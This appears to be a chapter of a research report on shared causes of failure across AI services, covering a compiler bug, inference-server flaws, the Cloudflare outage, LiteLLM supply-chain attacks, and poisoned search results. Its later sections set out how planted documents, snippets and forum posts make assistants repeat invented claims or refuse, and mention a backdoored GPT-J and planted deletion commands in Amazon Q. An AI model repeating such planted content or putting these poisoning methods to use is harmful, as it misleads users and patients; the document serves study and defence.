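### The Claude compiler bug

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's investigation found three unrelated bugs that overlapped in time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the output of three models. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip.

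The compiler, XLA, prepares models for Google's TPU chips. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it often picks from only the few most probable. Finding exactly those tokens is slow, so there is a faster, approximate method. A latent bug made XLA translate this method incorrectly. If such a bug drops the most probable token, the model's answer can be wrong even though its weights and probabilities are fine.

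The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) attributes faults in some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests to the same bug, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3 to the affected models. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4 because the wrong server setting also affected it during that period.

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. Using several kinds of chip limited the compiler bug to requests that ran on TPUs, since only those went through XLA's TPU compiler. But it also made the bugs harder to find, because each one had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic described the complaints as a "confusing mix of reports" that suggested no single cause.

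Pooling results from different platforms also makes a bug on one of them harder to detect. If a third of requests go to TPUs and a bug spoils 3% of the answers there, it spoils only 1% of answers overall. Detecting a change one third as large against the same background noise takes about nine times as many answers. Testing each platform separately avoids this problem and helps engineers find the cause of a fault that appears on only one platform.

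By 12 September, Anthropic had deployed mitigations for all three bugs. It promised more sensitive quality tests in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy. InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wondered whether the flexibility of three platforms was worth it. It probably is for reliability, but customers can't deliberately use that flexibility. Anthropic wants users to get the same quality whichever chip handles their request, and does not expect them to choose one. A company that used one Claude model to check another could have been running both on TPUs without knowing it.

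### ShadowMQ

In November 2025, the security company Oligo Security described a flaw it had found in inference software from several organisations and named it ShadowMQ.

Large models often run on several machines that exchange messages. Many inference libraries send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and package the data with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. Pickle stores instructions for rebuilding the data, the receiving program runs them when it opens the message, and these instructions can include any command. The affected libraries opened messages without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the right network port could take over the machine with a single message.

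Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. The table combines accounts from Oligo and The Hacker News, as of November 2025.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with the safer JSON format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025, but left the old one unfixed |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages are authentic, May 2025 |
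| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with the safer msgpack format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

At least some of these projects had copied the flaw. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence that the flaw spread from a single source is weaker. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but neither account gives evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA copied it from Meta. Like Knight and Leveson's students, their programmers may have made the same mistake independently, because pickle is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about the risk.

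ShadowMQ was therefore a common cause that did not come from a shared dependency. Companies often list the software packages each product needs so that they can check which products a reported flaw affects. But SGLang contained its own copy of the code and did not need vLLM. A company that ran one assistant on vLLM and its backup on SGLang would have had the same flaw in both, but searching its package list for vLLM would have found only the first. The list might show that both used ZeroMQ, but ZeroMQ is safe if the program handles messages properly. To find the flaw, someone has to search the code for places where it uses pickle to decode messages from the network.

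Copied code is also harder to repair than a shared package. If two products depend on one package, its developers can publish a single fix for both. For example, when vLLM changed its default engine, the code copied into SGLang stayed the same.

In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the same pattern in two more SGLang modules, one for generating images and other media and one for splitting work between machines. The SGLang team did not respond to his report or to repeated messages from the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and developers handle newly discovered flaws. The center made the flaws public in March, and version 0.5.10 of SGLang fixed them. In July, CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another case, which had no patch. The SGLang team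 had begun replacing pickle by then, but SGLang still allowed it by default.

These flaws were serious, but Orca knew of no attacks that used the ones Stepansky found, and SGLang was not exposed to the two network attacks in its default text-only setup. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers. But many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI systems. Oligo also listed well-known companies that have adopted SGLang, but the list does not show which features they had turned on or whether outsiders could reach their servers, so it does not measure harm either.

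### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, people around the world lost access to ChatGPT, Claude and many other services because of a fault at Cloudflare. The company relays traffic between websites and their visitors, stores copies of pages and blocks attacks. It serves about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also listed Character AI among the services users reported as down.

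Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the features that the model considers, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes. After the permissions change, the database query that generates the list began to return duplicate entries. The list grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than the limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it loaded the file.

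The engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had received the change, so some versions of the file were good and others bad. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down, although it ran on another company's infrastructure, and this made an attack seem more likely. The engineers stopped the automatic updates and restored an older file. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors, but some services took until 17:06 UTC, more than two and a half hours longer.

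The outage also kept customers from logging in to their Cloudflare control panel, because they first had to pass Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that customers who were not already logged in and had no access token could not make critical changes. Even an AI company with a second route to its servers could not have switched to it if it had to log in to the control panel first.

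On 5 December, another faulty change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes. Both changes reached the entire network within seconds. Cloudflare has since begun to introduce most such changes gradually, so it can catch a fault while it affects only a small share of traffic.

### Failing open and failing closed

The November outage caused some Cloudflare products to fail closed, which blocked people. One product failed partly open and let email through with weaker checks, and another failed in neither way.

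| Cloudflare product | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|
| New traffic software | Visitors got error pages (closed) |
| Access, which checks logins | Most people could not log in, and no failed login got through (closed) |
| Email Security | Email still arrived, but spam detection was less accurate (partly open) |
| Old traffic software | Traffic continued, but every request got a bot score of zero |

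The old traffic software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which meant "bot", so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. If zero had meant "human", the same fault would have let every bot in. This could happen with an AI filter that scores danger from 0 to 1. If a fault made it always return zero, the product would treat every request as safe, and nobody would see an error.

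Whether an AI safeguard fails open (allowing requests when it crashes) or fails closed (blocking them) can matter more than its miss rate. Suppose an assistant is protected by two filters that run on the same inference library and by its own refusals, and each of the three independently misses 5% of attacks. Normally, 0.0125% of attacks get past all three. If the library crashes both filters and they fail open, only the refusals remain and 5% of attacks get through, 400 times as many. If either filter fails closed, it blocks every attack but also every legitimate request.

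If a new configuration is faulty, Cloudflare's software now first tries to keep using the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that is impossible, each product fails open or closed, depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare chose open for its bot detection, which makes sense because a few hours of extra bots usually harm a website less than losing all its visitors. A hospital might reasonably choose closed for a filter that stops dangerous medical advice. Going back to an older version of the filter would help if an update to the filter caused the fault, but not if the fault was in the inference library that runs both versions.

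People can also make a system fail open by hand, by bypassing a broken safeguard to restore service. If they forget to reconnect it, the system stays without that protection after the outage ends. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency changes to their network routes and whether staff had moved work to unapproved online services.

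### Overlapping outages in 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages of a single service are common, but it is unusual for all three to be down at once.

Claude's problems began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, later confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic was probably one of these partners, because *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was renting a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic attributed its outage only to an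 "infrastructure issue", and nobody publicly confirmed a shared cause.

ChatGPT's outage looks more like a coincidence. It began at about 14:43, 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Users who switched from Claude and Grok might have overloaded ChatGPT, which would make its outage part of a cascade, but OpenAI did not mention this in its explanation.

A rough calculation supports treating the two overlaps differently. If two services each had an outage on one day in ten, at random times, their outages would begin within 7 minutes of each other about once every 28 years, and within 80 minutes about once every two and a half years. Real outages probably cluster at busy times and when engineers are making changes, so coincidences should be more frequent than this.

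Either way, a customer using ChatGPT as a backup for Claude had about half an hour that morning when both were faulty. A customer using Grok as the backup had a worse problem, because Claude and Grok may have depended on the same site.

A large Microsoft cloud outage in November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic as well as schools, governments and police departments, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Haranas attributes most of the year's major cloud incidents to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than attacks.

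### Faults missing from incident reports

An analyst cannot calculate a beta factor from these cases, because incident reports cover only faults that someone noticed and published. They also leave out most of the failures that had no shared cause, which the calculation needs.

Faults that make answers worse are more likely to go unreported than faults that cause outages. Cloudflare's automated tests detected its outage within minutes, but Anthropic took weeks to explain its bad answers, and the gradient accumulation error remained in widely used software for about three years after a researcher first noticed it. If people notice every outage but only one in ten faults that make answers worse, equal numbers of published reports would mean that the faults affecting answers were ten times as common.

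Reports also tend to describe one company's systems. Other companies use XLA, and if the same bug affected their models, they may never have noticed or may have fixed it without reporting it. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a compiler bug can make several models fail, but more models may have failed than it describes.

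## Incidents caused by tampered software releases

Attackers can deliberately turn a shared software package into a common cause of failure by getting malicious code into an official release. Companies then install the code as a routine update. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to language models.

### One gateway for many models

Each AI provider's service expects requests in a slightly different form. LiteLLM translates between these forms, so a program written for OpenAI's models can use more than 100 others. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data (*Three’s a Crowd*, 2026).

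A company can use LiteLLM inside a single application or run it as a gateway, a server through which all its applications reach their models. The gateway keeps the company's access keys for every provider in one database. Anyone who breaks into the server can therefore get all of those keys, as the Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out.

The documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, advertises a fallback feature that sends a failed request to another provider. Companies may therefore install LiteLLM to have a spare model, but the main model and the spare then both depend on the gateway. If a hospital reaches both its assistants through one gateway, a single break-in can expose the API keys to both. The hospital would then have to revoke both sets of keys at once, and neither assistant would work until the hospital installed new ones.

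### March 2026: the Trivy scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for finding known vulnerabilities in software. In late February, an intruder stole a credential from the Trivy project. Aqua Security began replacing its credentials on 1 March but did not replace them all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones, according to the security company Trend Micro. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to replace nearly every published version of a Trivy component with a malicious one.

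The LiteLLM team ran the scanner Trivy automatically in its release process. On 24 March, attackers bypassed that process and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable origin of the attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy with more certainty, along with malicious releases of a second package, telnyx.

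Both LiteLLM versions contained code that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers. One developer noticed because his computer ran out of memory shortly after he installed the package. The crash was an accidental side effect of the malicious code, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers also used a compromised account to close the public report of the problem, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes, and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

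LiteLLM reported that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

It took much longer to estimate who was affected. On 11 August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software, had been exposed. CloudSEK based this on data that the attackers had left in public, according to paddo's *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (2026). The figure is an estimate of exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts. Ofonagoro (2026) has the headline *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed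 Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, but the summary beneath it says only that the releases "may have" exposed them.

CloudSEK's pipeline count is also more than three times PyPI's download count. Some pipelines could have installed LiteLLM from copies on a company's own servers, which PyPI would not have counted. CloudSEK may have counted others because a stolen credential gave access to them, even though they never installed LiteLLM.

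### October 2026: the project's own release process

After March, the LiteLLM team rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. In October, an attacker published a malicious version through the new process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake made five months earlier.

On 27 May, a configuration file in one of the team's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used this key to enter the system. To let the agents access the project's code, the team had given them the credential of an account with full control over all its repositories. The attacker took that credential and used it to steal two engineers'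 credentials.

Only certain people could approve changes to the release repository, and this rule blocked the attacker's first attempt. The attacker then used the owner's credential to turn the rule off. Publishing also normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the team's office. Earlier that week, however, the team had relaxed this requirement so that it could release fixes more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

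On the day of the attack, LiteLLM reported that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account shows that the controls were not independent, because the owner's credential was enough to switch off the first and to obtain both identities that the second required. Wang acknowledges that the credential could also have removed the device requirement, so leaving that requirement in place might not have stopped the attack.

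LiteLLM's release process built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0 as if it were genuine. The version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed there until 13:23. The team also publishes LiteLLM as Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program and everything it needs. Removing the malicious images took until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people with access.

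*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised this as the behaviour of criminals who run AI models on other people's accounts and leave the account holders to pay. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

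| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | Credential exposed through Trivy | Master key exposed in May and never revoked |
| Publication | Uploaded around the release process | Built and signed by the release process |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
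| Official Docker images | Not affected | Affected |

### Who was exposed and who escaped

LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner to improve its security. A scanner in a release process often has legitimate access to the credentials stored there, so a compromised scanner can expose them. Filters can also expose credentials by accident. In March, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy access keys into logs when a customer's own filter returned the full details of a request.

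The compromise of Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM, which made this a cascade. A single malicious LiteLLM release then reached all of LiteLLM's users separately, so it was a common cause. PyPI warns that the cascade can continue if the stolen credentials include those of other developers, because the attackers can then tamper with those developers' packages too.

Automatic updates made users vulnerable at the same time. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version instead of a pinned one, which the user fixes in advance. A build pipeline that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had an 11% chance of installing the malicious code during the 2 hours and 32 minutes it was available in March. A pipeline that fetched the newest version every two hours was certain to install it, so two companies with such pipelines would both have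 done so that day, even if they had nothing else in common.

Some users had not chosen LiteLLM, because other packages, including frameworks for building AI agents, install it automatically. LiteLLM warned in March that this could expose people who did not know they had it. Martin reports that, according to Microsoft's analysis, the malicious code on a machine infected in October was designed to run whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. It could therefore steal keys from a product that did not use LiteLLM but shared a machine with one that did.

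Customers who ran the official Docker image escaped the March incident because the image's components were pinned, but in October the official images were malicious. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, notes that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images for a time. Customers who had chosen the "stable" label out of caution still got the malicious version if they fetched the image during those hours. Those who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were enterprise customers who received LiteLLM through a private release.

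### Earlier cases

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the daily test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, could also receive a malicious package that copied files and system information from their computers. Someone had uploaded the package to PyPI under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images, that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. After the developers removed these versions, the attackers uploaded two more using a credential that nobody had revoked. PyPI later analysed the attack. In 2026, Trivy's developers and the LiteLLM team also left at least one credential working despite knowing about an exposure.

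In a May 2026 campaign, attackers tampered with more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was mistralai, which programs can use to reach Mistral's models. LiteLLM connects to the same models but was not affected, because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of through the package. Two products can therefore depend on the same model without sharing the software that connects them to it.

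Model files can also carry malicious code. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face. These were mostly obscure uploads, not altered copies of popular models, so it is unlikely that many products used the same one. A tampered release of a leading Qwen or Llama model would be a far more serious common cause of failure.

### Stolen keys, lost safeguards and altered answers

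Neither LiteLLM attack is known to have disabled a safeguard or changed a model's answers. The attackers wanted credentials. Stealing a key does not in itself make an AI product fail, but the product can stop working if the company has to revoke its keys or a thief uses up the account's spending limit.

Other attackers have tried to change what an AI system does. In July 2025, someone inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon reported that an error in the added code stopped it from running. In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J as a demonstration and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name very similar to the original developer's. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered most other questions normally.

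A compromised gateway could do similar damage to many products at once. Companies can run their input and output filters inside LiteLLM. The October release also loaded tools that let the attacker run further commands on infected machines. An attacker who controlled a gateway could switch off its filters or rewrite answers from every model behind it. Using models from different developers would not help, because all their answers pass through the same gateway.

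Such changes might also go unnoticed for longer than stolen cloud accounts, which produce unexpected bills. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to immediately replace all credentials, search for the malicious file and check which versions they had installed. A company could do all of this without finding out whether its filters still worked. To find out, it would have to compare the gateway's settings with a copy from before the attack and send the filters requests they ought to block.

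## Shared search services and document collections

Many assistants search the web while they answer, so one false web page can mislead several of them. Its false claims can also reach customers sooner than a tampered software release, which can harm a company only after the company installs it.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a patient asks the hospital's first assistant whether a new painkiller is safe with alcohol. The assistant's software turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search service. The service looks them up in its index, a stored copy of part of the web that it updates regularly, and returns a ranked list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each. The software may then filter the list, reorder it or download some of the pages in full. It gives the model selected passages, and the model writes an answer with links to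 some of its sources.

An assistant that searches an organisation's own documents usually relies on software that cuts them into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and selects the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) explains that a planted page can change an answer only if the search returns the page and the model uses it. If the search returns the page with probability *r*, and the model then uses it with probability *u*, the page affects a share *r* × *u* of answers.

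A shared index can give two assistants the same false page. Suppose a search returns a false page for 2% of questions about painkillers, and each assistant, independently of the other, repeats the false claim half the time. Each assistant is then wrong on 1% of the questions. If they searched unrelated indexes and erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.01%. If they always retrieved the same pages, both would be wrong on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or 50 times as many. This ratio is 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of questions for which the search returns a false page, so assuming independence underestimates joint errors by the largest factor when false pages are rarely retrieved.

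### Where assistants search

AI companies disclose little about their search suppliers. Google's Gemini uses Google's own search engine, and Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing. OpenAI has named Bing as one of the outside services behind ChatGPT's search, and Anthropic listed Brave Search as a supplier in March 2025, when it added web search to Claude. A hospital that bought both Copilot and ChatGPT might therefore be searching the same index through both. But these disclosures do not show what share of queries goes to each supplier, and a company can change suppliers at any time.

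Researchers can instead compare the sources that assistants cite. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026. Four mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six are Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). Their answers contained 17,211 citations. The share of a tool's citations that went to its 20 most-cited websites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin.

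Liu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of sites on both tools' lists by the number on either list. The average for lists of 20 sites was 0.201, so two tools typically shared about seven of their most-cited sites. Google AI and Grok overlapped much more, with eight of their top ten sites in common, and both cited Reddit most often. Chinese and English-language tools overlapped less, although all ten tools cited the Chinese shopping site SMZDM.

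Some tools favour their owners' sites, which makes the tools' sources less alike. For example, 24.4% of citations from Baidu's tool Wenxin went to Baidu's own sites, about 14 times those sites' share of citations from other tools.

Two tools that both cite Reddit may be citing different discussions, so a better test compares individual pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compares the pages retrieved by three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. All three got Google results through the same service. Zhang and colleagues gave them 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel an internet contract. They looked for pages with user-written content, such as Reddit discussions, that an agent retrieved for at least two questions on the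 same topic.

Co-STORM had 54 recurring pages and STORM had 163, with 37 in common. This overlap is only 0.2 on the scale Liu and colleagues used, mainly because STORM retrieves many more pages. If someone plants a comment on one of Co-STORM's recurring pages, there is a 69% chance (37 in 54) that the page also recurs in STORM's searches.

Commercial research agents can differ much more. On the same questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. A false Reddit comment might therefore mislead Google's agent but rarely OpenAI's. This comparison is not conclusive, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

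AI systems inside one organisation can rely on exactly the same documents. If both of the hospital's assistants search the same folder of treatment guidelines, an outdated dose in that folder can reach patients through either assistant, even without an attacker. Buying a third assistant from another company would not help if it searched the same folder.

### Laboratory tests of poisoned retrieval

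The best-known attack on a document collection is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents. Each text planted in the collection had one part that resembled the target question, so that the software would select the text, and another that supported a false answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the system gave the false answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size offered little protection because the software passes on only the few passages that best match the question.

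A model may repeat a retrieved claim even when it conflicts with well-known facts. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* describes research in which answers could name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI after someone planted that claim in the collection. Shafran and colleagues showed that planted "blocker" documents can also make a system refuse to answer particular questions.

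These tests assumed that the attacker could add documents directly to the collection. That is realistic for the hospital's folder if many employees can add files to it, or if it includes documents from outsiders. It is much less realistic for the web, where a planted page has to enter a search index and rank above competing pages, and where moderators may delete it. A fixed test collection leaves out these obstacles.

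Zhang and colleagues tested conditions closer to real web search without posting anything false. Their program let the three agents search normally, then altered some of the results before the agents received them. For each agent and topic, it chose the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending something that didn't exist. In one case, this was a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca, which the agent then described as "highly recommended".

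| Agent | Search returned the altered page (*r*) | Report named the invented item, if the page was returned (*u*) | Report named the invented item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The success rate of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract counts only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%. The agents never named the invented item when the search did not return the page.

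In a second version of the test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents full Reddit discussions and added a comment of about 130 words to the end of up to three discussions per topic. The added text typically made up less than 4% of everything an agent retrieved, but the reports still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs in which it was present.

Results varied by topic. When the altered page was present, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. On two topics about dietary supplements, the agents rarely or never retrieved the chosen page, because few user-written pages recurred in the searches.

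After Zhang and colleagues released a draft, moderators of Reddit groups about supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from posts in similar groups, and it recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. Even a low rate matters, because readers might look for the compound and take whatever a seller sends them.

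These figures don't measure how often a real comment would succeed. Search engines choose which words to put in a snippet and might never choose the planted ones. Moderators might remove the comment before a search engine records it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might judge sources better. On the other hand, the false text always came last in the tests, where some agents were least likely to read it.

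The experiment also did not measure joint failures, because Zhang and colleagues chose the altered page separately for each agent. Suppose one comment reached two agents on the same 60% of questions, and each agent independently repeated it on half of those questions. Both would repeat it on 15% of all questions, compared with 9% if their searches were also independent.

### A field test with an invented concept

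In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published false material on three subjects they considered harmless: an invented technical concept, an opinion on a technology debate and an invented product. They put one post on each subject on nine websites that the ten search tools often cited, such as Medium, YouTube and Zhihu. They used ordinary accounts and had no special access to the search tools. Each post contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then asked all ten tools the same questions every day for a week.

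| Subject | Tools that cited a post within a week | Answers citing a post* | Answers repeating a distinctive detail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin, Yuanbao | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | Perplexity, Qwen, Wenxin | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | Doubao, Qwen, Wenxin | 36% | 5% |

*Counting only tools that cited a post, from the day they first did so.

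Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools had cited the concept and that the other subjects mostly had no effect. That is correct for the four English-language tools, of which only Perplexity cited either of the other subjects. Eight tools cited the concept if the Chinese ones are included.

Some tools cited the false content without adopting it. Perplexity and Yuanbao cited posts about the concept but never repeated a distinctive detail, whereas Doubao repeated such a detail in 66% of its answers after it first cited a post.

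The invented concept was an easy case for an attacker because nobody else had written about it, so a tool that searched for it could find only the planted posts. The test therefore measured whether tools would rely on a claim that no other source confirmed, not whether they would choose a false page over a true one. The opinion posts had to compete with many existing pages and did much worse.

Competition does not fully explain the results, however, because nobody else had written about the invented product either. The type of question may also have mattered. To explain what a concept means, a tool needs a page about that concept, but it can answer a question about what to buy by recommending real products. Liu and colleagues changed the subject and the type of question together, so they could not separate these explanations.

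They also repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and entertainment programmes, and put three posts on the web about each. Although the first invented product had reached only three tools, at least one tool cited or repeated the posts for nine of the ten new subjects.

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching posts about little-known places, and put one of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they seldom or never cited. In all five pairs, the post on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool used one. On the researchers' own WordPress site, no tool cited any of the 40 posts within a week.

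This makes a few popular websites an important common cause of failure. If several tools favour the same site, an attacker does not need to know which index each tool uses. These sites are often easy to post on. When the researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

Companies already sell this service as generative engine optimization, which means writing and placing content so that AI tools will cite it. Liu and colleagues paid one company $14 to promote an invented microscopy technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes, the company had put 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. One purchase is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that an attack can cost very little.

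### The same questions or only similar rates

Liu and colleagues' ten additional subjects give a rough idea of whether tools fail together. The numbers of tools that cited a planted post were 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, so the average tool cited the posts on 49% of subjects. Two tools chosen at random both cited the posts 26% of the time, compared with at most 24% if the tools had acted independently.

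The dependence between tools was weak on average. When one tool cited a planted post on a subject, the chance that another did too was about 54%, compared with an overall rate of 49%. The difference comes entirely from the one subject on which no tool cited a planted post, and ten subjects are too few for a precise estimate. Pairs with similar sources, such as Google AI and Grok, may be much more dependent than this average, which includes many pairs of one Chinese and one English-language tool.

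A second tool would still have been a poor check, because each tool cited the planted posts so often. If a user had consulted two tools, both would have cited the posts on about a quarter of the subjects. Replacing one with a tool that used a different index would have helped little unless the new tool was also less likely to rely on such posts.

Many audits report only average error rates, which cannot show whether tools fail on the same questions. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study in Columbia Journalism Review, tested whether eight tools could identify the source of a passage from a news article. Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy* reports that the study used 200 articles from 20 publishers and that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. With each tool wrong on exactly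 60% of the articles, all eight would be wrong on about three of the 200 if their errors were independent, and on 120 if they always failed on the same articles.

Google listed each article among its top three results for the same passage, so missing pages probably do not explain most of these errors. The tools may have used weaker search services, or their models may have misused the search results. The test included Grok-2 and Grok-3, so its error rates are out of date.

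AI tools do not always respond alike to the same false source. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* describes a parody paper that mentioned "Kyloren syndrome", a disease named after a *Star Wars* character. The paper caused only one of three tools to fail. Google's AI Overview presented the disease as real, while ChatGPT recognised the paper as satire and Perplexity did not cite it.

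In the other hoax, a researcher named Osmanovic Thunström published fake papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all described the condition as real, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented a Fake Eye Condition*. The papers were easy to recognize as fake because they came from a nonexistent university and stated that their contents were made up, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

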